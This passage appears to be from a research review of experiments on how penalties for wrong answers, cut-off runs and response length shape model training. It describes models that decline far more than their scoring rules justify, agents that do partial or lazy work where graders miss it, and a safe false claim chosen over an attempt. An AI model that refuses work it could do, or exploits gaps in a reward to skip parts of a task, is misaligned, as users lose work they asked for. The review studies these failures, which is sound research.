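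With no penalty, the model almost never declined and solved about 84% of the test puzzles. With a penalty of λ = 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. The models trained at penalties of 1, 2 and 5 all declined far more hard puzzles than easy ones, which is the local avoidance one would expect from a penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues report that wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, but their figures don't all agree. Elsewhere, they give the λ = 1 model 77.5% right answers and 19.5% refusals, which leaves 3% for everything else.

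At λ = 10, training was much less smooth. About 80 steps in, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it was declining 10% of the easy puzzles and still more than 95% of the hard ones. At λ = 20, the model ended up declining everything.

The model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 almost certainly attempted too few puzzles. When Mohamadi and colleagues rescored the λ = 10 model's answers with a penalty of 20, that model averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that declines everything earns 0. Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same puzzles, so a much better policy was available, but the harsher penalty kept the λ = 20 model from learning it. The λ = 20 model might have recovered later, as the λ = 10 model did, but training stopped after 312 steps.

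Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary spike at λ = 10 as the model learning where to decline. The length limit could also explain part of it. Training cut off any response at 4,096 tokens and deducted 0.5λ points for it. At first, this happened to about 25% of responses to easy puzzles and 90% of responses to hard ones. Even if every finished response to an easy puzzle had been right, the average reward for attempting one would have been

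0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5λ,

which is negative when λ is above 6. At λ = 10, the model was therefore better off declining even easy puzzles until its responses got shorter. For hard puzzles, the same calculation gives a limit of only about 0.22, so at every nonzero penalty in the experiment the model initially did better by declining them.

The model was penalized both for wrong answers and for running out of tokens, which makes it harder to say what it learned to avoid. When Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 refusals, 59% gave reasons such as "This is taking too long", and only 23% said that the puzzle was too hard. But the prompt had told the model to decline if it couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, so it may have been repeating the instructions.

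### Did the penalty cost the model skill?

A model that declines hard puzzles gets less practice at finishing them. By the end of training, it might be declining puzzles it could solve, or puzzles it never learned to solve. In both cases, the penalty would have reduced the number of right answers, but only the first case is under-attempting.

The published averages don't show whether the λ = 1 model's refusals were sensible or far too cautious. The λ = 0 model solved 84% of all puzzles, so even if all its errors were on hard puzzles, it must have solved at least 52% of those. The λ = 1 model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles, so it solved at most 40%. The penalty therefore reduced the number of right answers by at least 12 per 100 hard puzzles. But the λ = 0 model's accuracy on the puzzles that the λ = 1 model declined could be anything from 20% to nearly 100%, a range that includes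 the break-even probability of 50% at λ = 1.

Individual puzzles show that at least some refusals were too cautious, or that the model had lost skill. The λ = 0 model solved one puzzle 84.4% of the time, while the λ = 1 model declined it 53.1% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues also list five puzzles that the λ = 10 model was especially reluctant to answer. The λ = 0 model solved three of these at least 98% of the time, well above the break-even probability of 91%, but the λ = 10 model declined them about 70 to 80% of the time. In one refusal, it followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model and gave up just before the solution. The λ = 0 model solved the other two puzzles 86 to 88% of the time, so declining them was correct under the rule. The researchers picked extreme examples, which don't show how common the problem is.

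In other examples, the penalised model was better. On one puzzle, the λ = 0 model was wrong 93.8% of the time, while the λ = 1 model was right 42.2% of the time.

Retrying declined puzzles gives the best evidence that the λ = 1 model kept most of its skill. Whenever the model declined, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again, up to 64 times in total. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so it solved about 79% of the puzzles it stopped declining. Taking the most common of many answers from the λ = 0 model raised that model's accuracy only to 88%.

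The model could keep declining until it found a line of reasoning it trusted, so this isn't quite a forced attempt. On its first try, it might have been right to think it was stuck. A cleaner test would make the λ = 1 model answer every puzzle once and compare its accuracy on the hard ones with the λ = 0 model's. Without that comparison, we can say that the penalty didn't destroy the model's ability to solve the puzzles, but not whether it slowed the learning of some skills.

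### Mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They first trained the model briefly without an error penalty so that it learned the answer format. The table gives the results on 2,538 problems that weren't used for training. The last column compares each model with the one in the row above and gives the share of right answers among the additional answers that the more cautious model declined to give.

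| λ | Break-even probability | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right answers among those given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 88% |

The λ = 1 model avoided almost half of the errors while giving up very few right answers. The λ = 2 model declined more often, and 90% of the further answers it gave up would have been right. Under its scoring rule, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 67%, so it would have scored slightly better by behaving like the λ = 1 model. The models trained at λ = 5 and λ = 10 were close to break-even. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they are only a rough guide to what happened on particular problems,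 but they suggest mild overcaution at most.

The researchers also gave the λ = 0 model the problems that each penalised model declined at least half the time. It solved 33.6% of the λ = 1 model's declined problems and 75.2% of the λ = 10 model's. Each figure is below the break-even probability for that penalty, so declining the whole set was better than answering all of it. But a set averaging 75.2% could easily include many problems that the model would get right more than 91% of the time, and declining those would still be under-attempting.

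As in Che and colleagues' experiment, the grader penalised some correct answers. Between 10% and 21% of the answers it marked wrong differed from the reference answer only in notation, such as how a fraction was typeset. At λ = 5, a model could lose five points for such a difference.

The MATH runs also show a drawback of training models to report confidence instead of declining. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a reward like the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, then withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below break-even. At λ = 10, 42.7% of its answers were right and 2.6% were wrong, with the rest withheld. The model trained to decline directly answered many more questions with nearly the same error rate, getting 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. At λ = 0, the two methods performed about equally. Reporting confidence avoids the collapse that Che and colleagues found, but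 a model whose reports are slightly inaccurate can still answer far too few questions when the threshold is high.

A third set of runs used multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset, on which the λ = 0 model was right about half the time. At λ = 2, the trained model answered 21% of the questions and got 75.5% of those right. At λ = 5, it answered 7% and got 87.0% right. At λ = 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions. The λ = 20 puzzle model behaved almost the same way, but here declining was probably reasonable. At λ = 10, answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above 91%, and the λ = 5 model's accuracy was lower than that even on the few questions it answered.

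The λ = 2 run matters for Che and colleagues' theory because its training questions met their condition for overshooting. Before penalty training, the model was 48% accurate, so answering every question would have lost about 0.56 points per question. It still learned to answer a small, well-chosen set of questions. One plausible reason is that this model could write out its reasoning before deciding whether to answer, so its decision could depend on how the reasoning had gone, whereas Che and colleagues' model had to decide with its first token. The experiments also differ in other ways. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to answer some questions even when the penalty is high enough that answering all of them would lose points.

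### A race between improving and giving up

Bottman and Oblomkov looked for a way to predict, before training, whether a model will stop answering. The small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has a break-even penalty of 2.34 on grade-school maths problems. They predicted that this would be the critical penalty, and trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below it.

| Penalty, relative to the critical value | λ | Break-even probability | Runs | Problems declined at the end |
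|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | about 6% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% |

Before training, the model declined 2% of the problems, so penalties below the critical value barely changed its behaviour. At four times the critical value, it declined nearly everything, including every problem it had solved in all eight of its attempts before training. It's very unlikely that all of those problems were below break-even, so some of the declining was under-attempting. Eight successes don't prove that the chance of success on any one problem was above 90%, since a model with exactly a 90% chance would succeed in all eight attempts 43% of the time.

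The run at 1.25 times the critical value seems to contradict the prediction, since the model kept answering even though answering lost points on average at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that a penalty above the critical value makes answers less common, but the answers the model still gives improve its accuracy. If its accuracy passes the break-even probability while answers are still common, answering starts to gain points on average and the model continues. If answers become too rare first, the model has little left to learn from and stops answering.

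In the 1.25 run, accuracy on the training problems passed the required 75% within 40 steps. At four times the critical value, accuracy rose to 77% in one run and 80% in the other, short of the 90% needed to break even, and the model stopped answering between about steps 40 and 80. Skipping hard problems doesn't fully explain the rise, because accuracy also rose at the lowest penalty, where the model answered nearly everything, from 71% to 79% in one run and from 73% to 79% in the other.

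The researchers tested the race more thoroughly on a logic task in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. Claiming that it followed earned a fixed payoff, even without a proof. Saying that it didn't follow could earn more, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. When the statement didn't follow, the unproved claim was therefore a safe option, much like declining in the maths runs, and writing the list was an attempt. (The safe option here was a false claim and not an honest refusal.)

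To test whether the model kept attempting tasks because it was improving, Bottman and Oblomkov added a control that rewarded attempts at random, with a fixed probability of 77%, the model's success rate before training. The average reward for an attempt was therefore the same in both conditions at the start, but in the control, getting better at the tasks did not increase it.

The researchers set the rewards so that an attempt was initially worth 5% less than the safe option. In all four runs with the real checker, the share of cases the model attempted fell at first, to as little as 6% in one run, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. In all four runs with random rewards, that share ended at 1% or less. The model's success rate under the real checker had risen from 77% to about 86%, enough to make attempts worthwhile. The researchers estimate that only about one point of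 the 12-point improvement in the attempts made during training came from choosing easier cases.

The model can keep making attempts only if training starts close to the critical value. When an attempt was initially worth 20% less than the safe option, every run with the real checker also collapsed. At 7% less, one of two runs ended with the model attempting most of the cases, and the other had not settled either way after 100 steps. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the critical value, including some on a harder version of the task, the model kept making attempts in five of the runs with the checker and in none of those with random rewards.

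This is strong evidence for the race on the logic task. The maths task gives weaker support because only one run was in the relevant range and there was no random-pay control. The race could also explain, as Bottman and Oblomkov suggest, why the puzzle model nearly stopped answering at λ = 10 and then recovered. Its responses became shorter and were more often complete as training went on, which made answering more worthwhile.

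The race also means that a penalty can be too high early in training and appropriate later. On the harder logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model under a scoring rule that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, then switched to one under which their original model tended to give up. In three runs, the model ended up attempting 78 to 82% of cases, compared with 20 to 47% when they used the second rule from the start. The MATH and medical models may have benefited in a similar way, because both trained without an error penalty before one was introduced.

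Collapsed models also seem to keep some of the relevant knowledge. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the logic model's internal activations to tell whether a statement followed logically. The classifier could still do this after the model had stopped making attempts. This suggests that the model's reports had changed more than its ability to distinguish the statements, though it doesn't prove that the model could still write a valid list.

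### Other penalised runs

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on factual questions using GRPO, with a fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The models kept declining a meaningful share of questions throughout training, but declining didn't become their main response. When the researchers used a simpler reward that treated declining the same as a wrong answer, the rate of declining quickly fell to nearly zero.

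They also tracked declining separately in two kinds of groups. In groups where the model sometimes declined and sometimes answered correctly, declining became less common over time, while in groups where training favoured declining, it became more common. This is the desired result, but the researchers describe the first kind of group too broadly. They say training penalises declining whenever the group contains at least one right answer. At λ = 1, this is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

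The TruthRL result fits the other experiments because its penalty was mild, and Mohamadi and colleagues' models trained with λ = 1 also avoided collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for declining, which is equivalent to penalties between 0.03 and 1.86 under Mohamadi and colleagues' conversion. The full collapses happened at much higher penalties, from 4.5 in Che and colleagues' runs to 20 in the puzzle experiment.

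Bottman and Oblomkov describe two other studies from 2026 that found related problems. In *KARL*, Gao and colleagues found that a fixed reward of this kind made models too cautious early in training and that the caution persisted, so they let the model explore first and then taught it when to decline. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora and colleagues found that a model can collapse into giving a safe fallback response, which they attributed to learning signals that vanish when the model nearly always chooses that response. Neither study is an exact replication, but both support the idea that early avoidance can become self-sustaining.

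### What happens when only success is rewarded

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't penalise errors, and the evidence suggests that models trained this way attempt questions they should decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that some false answers arise in pretraining, because a model can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, and that later training and testing provide no incentive to stop guessing. They want developers to change how the main existing tests are scored, because adding a few tests for false answers would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

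Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether a stated penalty is enough to change this behaviour. They gave 11 models questions in grade-school maths (GSM8K), medicine (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The prompts allowed "I don't know" as an answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt stated no penalty.

On the maths questions, the models hardly ever declined at any penalty. On the medical questions, they never declined, although 6 to 36% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of λ = 100, even a model with 94% accuracy would lose more than five points per question on average, while declining every question would lose none. DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest response to an ambiguous question, but then gave a wrong answer.

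The penalty had a larger effect on the science questions. GPT-4o declined 4.91% of them with no stated penalty and 20.76% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. These models responded to the penalty when the questions were hard enough, but much less than the scoring rule required.

This test has two limitations. The prompt told the models to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which could have encouraged them to answer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and more recent ones might behave differently. But Mohamadi and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a small model they trained themselves. Before any penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the model's rate of declining medical questions from 6.6% to 5.9%.

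Other studies use questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with questions that left out necessary information, rested on false premises or had unknown answers. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but this still doesn't appear in their answers.

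Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that after standard reinforcement learning on maths problems, most of their models declined fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions. When they made unanswerable problems 10% of the training data and rewarded declining them, the share of questions Qwen2.5-7B declined in one set of unanswerable maths problems rose from 1% to 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions usually fell only slightly.

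These tests have limited relevance to hard tasks, because a model has some chance of solving a hard problem but none of solving an impossible one. A model that does poorly on AbstentionBench because it is far too willing to answer impossible questions could still give up too soon on hard ones.

Still, the controlled comparisons are fairly consistent. With no penalty (λ = 0), models answer almost everything. With a moderate penalty, they decline mainly the questions they are likely to get wrong. If the penalty is far too high for their accuracy, they may stop answering altogether. The same algorithm can therefore train models to attempt too many questions or too few, depending on the rewards, so evidence of one isn't evidence against the other.

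### When the rule changes

When Mohamadi and colleagues rescored their λ = 10 MATH model's answers with no penalty for errors, the model averaged 0.640 points per problem, compared with 0.890 for the λ = 0 model. A model that stayed this cautious after the penalty was removed would lose a quarter of a point per problem.

But this rescoring didn't test carry-over, because the researchers used the same answers for every penalty, and the model had produced them after being told that it would lose 10 points for an error. To test carry-over, they would have had to tell the model that errors no longer carried a penalty and then collect new answers.

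After training on short MedMCQA questions, their λ = 5 medical model answered only 5.6% of the much longer patient cases in MedQA. It got 85.7% of those right, slightly above break-even. This shows that learned avoidance can spread to a new question format, though the avoidance was appropriate here because the same penalty still applied.

In a more informative experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH, choosing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model declined more often at higher penalties, but its decline rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

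This model behaved much like one trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. It had apparently learned one level of caution and adjusted it only slightly to the stated rule. That would make it too cautious when errors carried no penalty and not cautious enough when the penalty was high. Mohamadi and colleagues mention a similar result by Wu and colleagues, who stated a confidence threshold in the prompt during training and found that their model didn't adapt to it.

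Caution learned under high penalties seems to affect the model's responses under low ones, which makes carry-over plausible. The experiment isn't a direct test of this, though, because the model received penalties throughout training and saw only maths problems. A coding assistant works in a very different situation, with no stated scoring rule and no obvious option to decline.

When a question has no right answer, a model trained at λ = 0 earns nothing whether it answers or declines, so its habit of answering such questions must come from elsewhere. Ordinary questions are a likely source. Song, Shi and Zhao also found that models trained to decline artificial unanswerable maths problems declined more often on other kinds of questions. If willingness to answer and willingness to decline can both spread beyond the questions used in training, excessive caution could probably spread too.

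## Rewards that make less work pay

A programming agent usually gets no reward for declining a task. It has to submit something, and the grader scores that submission. If training teaches such an agent to avoid hard work, the agent will submit short or partial work. The cause could be a penalty for failing, but it could also be a reward that penalizes effort.

### A price on length

Suppose a model has to answer and loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. As with the shortcuts discussed earlier, extra thinking raises the expected score if the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by 1 + λ, exceeds the points lost to the extra tokens. The table compares a response of 2,000 tokens with one of 12,000, which loses 0.10 points more. The gains shown are before that deduction.

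| Problem | Chance of success, short response | Chance of success, long response | Gain from the long response, λ = 0 | Gain from the long response, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With no error penalty, the long response is worth its extra length only on the medium problem. The best length rises with difficulty and then falls, so the model would seem to give up on hard problems even though it isn't penalised for failing. An error penalty of 1 makes the long response worthwhile on the hard problem too. When a model can't decline, penalising errors favours more work, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

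GRPO can magnify a small length penalty. If all eight responses to a hard problem fail, their rewards differ only because of length. Suppose four of the failures took 2,000 tokens and four took 12,000, so that the short ones score 0.05 above the group's average reward and the long ones 0.05 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which turns them into +1 and −1. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same result. On problems the model never solves, even a tiny length penalty could therefore push the model strongly towards shorter failures.

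How much harm a length penalty does depends on the problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared accuracy at different response lengths in models that had no training on length. On easy questions, accuracy was high at nearly every length, and on the hardest it was low at every length. On questions the models solved some of the time, accuracy peaked when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or longer. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a length penalty does the most damage on partly solvable questions. Cutting effort on hopeless ones does little harm at test time, but it might do more in training, where the model would learn from rare successes.

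Training on some problems can also change the length of responses to others. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses got longer during GRPO training on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. This happened even on problems that the model already solved every time, where all the advantages were zero, so the change must have come from updates on other problems. A model trained to be brief on easy problems might therefore become too brief on hard ones, though this experiment only observed growth.

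### Counting a cut-off run as a failure

When training scores cut-off responses as failures, a quick guess can become a better choice than careful work. On an easy problem, careful work finishes in time on 95% of tries and is right on 95% of those, so it succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a guess. On a hard problem, careful work finishes on only 25% of tries and is right on 40% of those, so it succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 15% for a guess. Guessing is then the better choice regardless of the size of the error penalty, because it fails less often.

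If developers instead leave the cut-off runs out of the update, the model learns only from runs that finished, and careful work then has a success rate of 40%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested this change on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, with no option to decline. Ordinary GRPO, which also penalised cut-off responses, reached 30% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. Leaving those responses out raised the score to 36%.

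*DAPO* attributes the improvement to a less noisy reward, because the old rule had penalised sound reasoning just for being long. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but a higher average score doesn't show whether the first model had been rushing hard problems.

The developers then added a length penalty that rises gradually from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1. An earlier change had raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%, and the length penalty raised it to 41%. A length penalty can therefore improve accuracy, at least when it applies only to very long responses.

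*VL Norm* (2025) got worse results with both remedies when it trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. Leaving cut-off responses out of training produced the longest responses, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the length limit. The gradual penalty produced the shortest responses, and *VL Norm* concludes that this penalty limited exploration and performance.

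### A reward that leaves out part of the job

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, write new tests and update the manual, but the grader only runs the existing tests. The agent passes 80% of the time whether it does the whole job or only fixes the bug. If the reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens used, both options earn the same on average. If the reward falls by 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens and the extra work takes 6,000 tokens, fixing only the bug earns 0.06 points more. An error penalty doesn't affect this gap, because both options fail equally often.

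Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, calls a model that exploits such a gap in the reward a "clever slacker". Xu's mathematical analysis shows why a small change in the reward can have a large effect. When two responses tie for the highest reward, the best policy can choose either, but any penalty for length, however small, makes the shorter one strictly better. A bonus for varied responses makes the change more gradual. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1 in the example above, the best policy skips the extra work with odds of e^(0.06/0.1) to 1, or about 65% of the time. If the penalty were ten times smaller, the best policy would skip the work only about 51% of the time.

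Finished models have shown this kind of partial work. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. It wrote 988 words when they told it to be exhaustive and made its sampling more random, so it was capable of the full length. In another test, they asked for eight items and it gave five. The study used only three prompts and didn't examine training, so a gap in the reward is just one possible cause.

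Gaps in automatic graders are a practical concern for developers. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to screen computer-generated tasks for an agent that types commands into a terminal. On its main pass over 15,000 tasks, the auditor accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and marked the rest as borderline. Its reasons for rejection included graders too weak to check the stated goal, which would let an agent skip work, and hidden requirements, where the grader penalises the agent for something that wasn't in the instructions. Hidden requirements make even careful, complete work less likely to succeed, so they give the model less reason to do it.

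### An agent that leaves the work to its partner

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied laziness in two agents that solve maths problems by taking turns. One plans and the other carries out the steps. Both use the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets the same reward, based on the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or just repeated what the planner had written.

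The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents' messages mattered before training, but afterwards the second agent's mattered much less. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

The researchers trace this partly to a formula that divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both succeed with an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short one's next move three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter, so the formula favored them.

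The formula has the opposite effect when both conversations fail. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −1/2 in the short conversation and −1/6 in the long one, so training discourages the short one more. The bias towards fewer turns therefore comes from successes. Zhang and colleagues claim that training discourages the short failed conversation less, but this doesn't follow from their formula.

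Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it, so it must have other causes. Telling the agents to avoid trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, and the researchers' training method reached 78.4%.

### Terminal agents that stop too soon or too late

An agent can learn to quit early without any reward. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's completed terminal sessions. They cut the sessions off at about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens and ran each resulting agent eight times on every test task.

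The agent trained on the shortest sessions, cut off at 4,000 tokens, tended to stop too soon and succeeded on 78 attempts. The 12,000-token agent succeeded on 111 and the 16,000-token agent on 110, but the 16,000-token agent's successful runs took 12.7 rounds on average, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token agent. The researchers interpret this as persisting too long. The 4,000-token agent may have stopped early because the cutoff removed the endings of all longer sessions, so it only saw how short jobs end.

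The agent in *T1* learned from rewards over up to 300 turns per task. In an early attempt, it earned a reward only if it passed every check, and it never surpassed the imitation-trained model it started from. A later version earned credit for each check it passed, and reinforcement learning raised its score on 89 test tasks from 49.4% to 64.0%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, passing seven of ten checks earns no more than doing nothing, so partial credit gives the agent more incentive to keep working. However, the two versions may have used different training tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

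The same system starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest ones. The agent isn't penalised for being slow, but it can't learn from cancelled attempts that would have succeeded. This could favour short runs, much as a length limit would.

### Do reasoning models give up on hard puzzles?

A much-discussed result from Apple seems to show models giving up. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four kinds of puzzles they could make harder by adding pieces. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

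As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the point where accuracy fell to almost zero, they started writing less, even though they were mostly well below their length limits. The decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A penalty on length would produce this rise and fall. But the researchers tested finished models, so they couldn't trace the pattern to a particular reward. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to explain this way, because *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the model's ability to correct and refine its own reasoning to simple accuracy rewards alone, which include no obvious penalty on length. A limit on response length during training could still have acted as one.

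Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test itself caused much of the collapse. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, so a model loses nothing by stopping early.

The complaint about the Tower of Hanoi was that the list of moves gets too long. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, 12 need 41,000 and 13 need 82,000. A full answer therefore exceeds the 64,000-token limit only with 13 or more disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that they stopped because they misjudged how much they could write, and cites a response that broke off "to avoid making this too long". In a small test, several models wrote a short program that solves the 15-disk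 puzzle, which shows that they knew the method but not that they could carry out every move. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen meant the reply as a joke and that it contains many mistakes, so its claims need independent support.

Later experiments support the complaint about River Crossing but not the one about length limits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no response reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled with puzzles of about eight disks or more. It also used fewer total tokens on these larger puzzles, partly because trials ended at the first mistake, but the average per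 request fell too.

The same researchers found a different pattern when two agents worked on the puzzle together. The agents kept using many tokens even when failing, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini used the most tokens on the cases it found hardest, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A general tendency to avoid hard puzzles would have reduced its token use on the hardest cases.

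Small execution errors could explain much of the collapse in accuracy. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would complete the 31 moves for five disks 86% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 28% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks 0.6% of the time. With a penalty of even 0.001 points per 1,000 tokens, the model would score higher on average by not writing out the ten-disk solution. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm didn't help, which also suggests that execution is the problem. As Goedecke replied in a blog post, the models already knew the algorithm.

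Some later models can carry out much longer procedures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could complete in one response. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was different, but these results suggest that the point of collapse in 2025 wasn't a fixed limit for reasoning models.

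On other tasks, models often fail after thinking for too long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to maths problems by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among the shorter responses and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest tenth. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that a small Qwen model answered questions about people's beliefs and intentions better when researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens than when it reasoned without a limit or didn't reason at all. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared people with six open-weight reasoning models and found that the models persisted where people disengaged.

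*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines. The stronger models concentrated their thinking on the harder tasks, while the weaker ones thought for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. The weaker models used their effort poorly, but they didn't reduce it on hard tasks.

The Apple result is therefore weak evidence that models learn to avoid failure. Failures on the impossible River Crossing puzzles were the test's fault. On the Tower of Hanoi, it seems more likely that the models had learned to keep their responses to a familiar length, since they stopped well before their limits and the drop varied between models. The models might also have been responding to their low chance of success, but the experiment didn't vary the penalty for failing, so it can't separate these explanations.

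### Which findings involve a penalty for failure?

| Finding | What could favour less work | Did training penalise failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off responses in *DAPO* | A length limit, with cut-off runs scored as wrong | Yes, but the model couldn't decline |
| Gradual length charge in *DAPO* | A direct price on very long responses | Yes, separately from the length charge |
| Xu's "clever slacker" | Unrewarded parts of the task, plus any price on effort | Not needed for the effect |
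| Lazy agents in Zhang and colleagues' study | Stronger reinforcement of short successes | Failures pushed towards more turns |
| Early stopping in Dang and colleagues' study | Imitation of shortened examples | No |
| Shorter reasoning in Shojaee and colleagues' study | Unknown | Unknown |

*DAPO* comes closest to testing the hypothesis, but its length limit, rather than the error penalty, could make a quick guess score better than careful work. None of these studies varied the error penalty while keeping the penalty for effort fixed, so none can show that penalising failure makes models do less. For a model that can't decline a task, this effect is most likely where the grader detects mistakes but not missing work.

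## Tests in which models choose or skip tasks

If training has made models generally averse to hard work, they should show it when they can choose what to do. An informal experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum tested this. The author gave chatbots 20 very difficult maths puzzles, written by a language model, and told them to score as many points as they could. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing. In a second version, the chatbots also had "lifelines", usually ten, each of which let them skip a puzzle for zero points.

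The chatbots, which included ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, attempted every puzzle when they had no lifelines. With ten lifelines, they typically skipped two or three puzzles. A base model from Meta's Llama family skipped none. The author concluded that post-training in effect punishes models for wrong answers, so they learn to avoid questions they might get wrong.

### What the free skips show

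The experiment is directly relevant to the hypothesis because it states no penalty for errors or effort, so models never gain anything by skipping tasks. If penalties in training caused the skipping, it would also be an example of carry-over from training, since the prompt sets no penalty.

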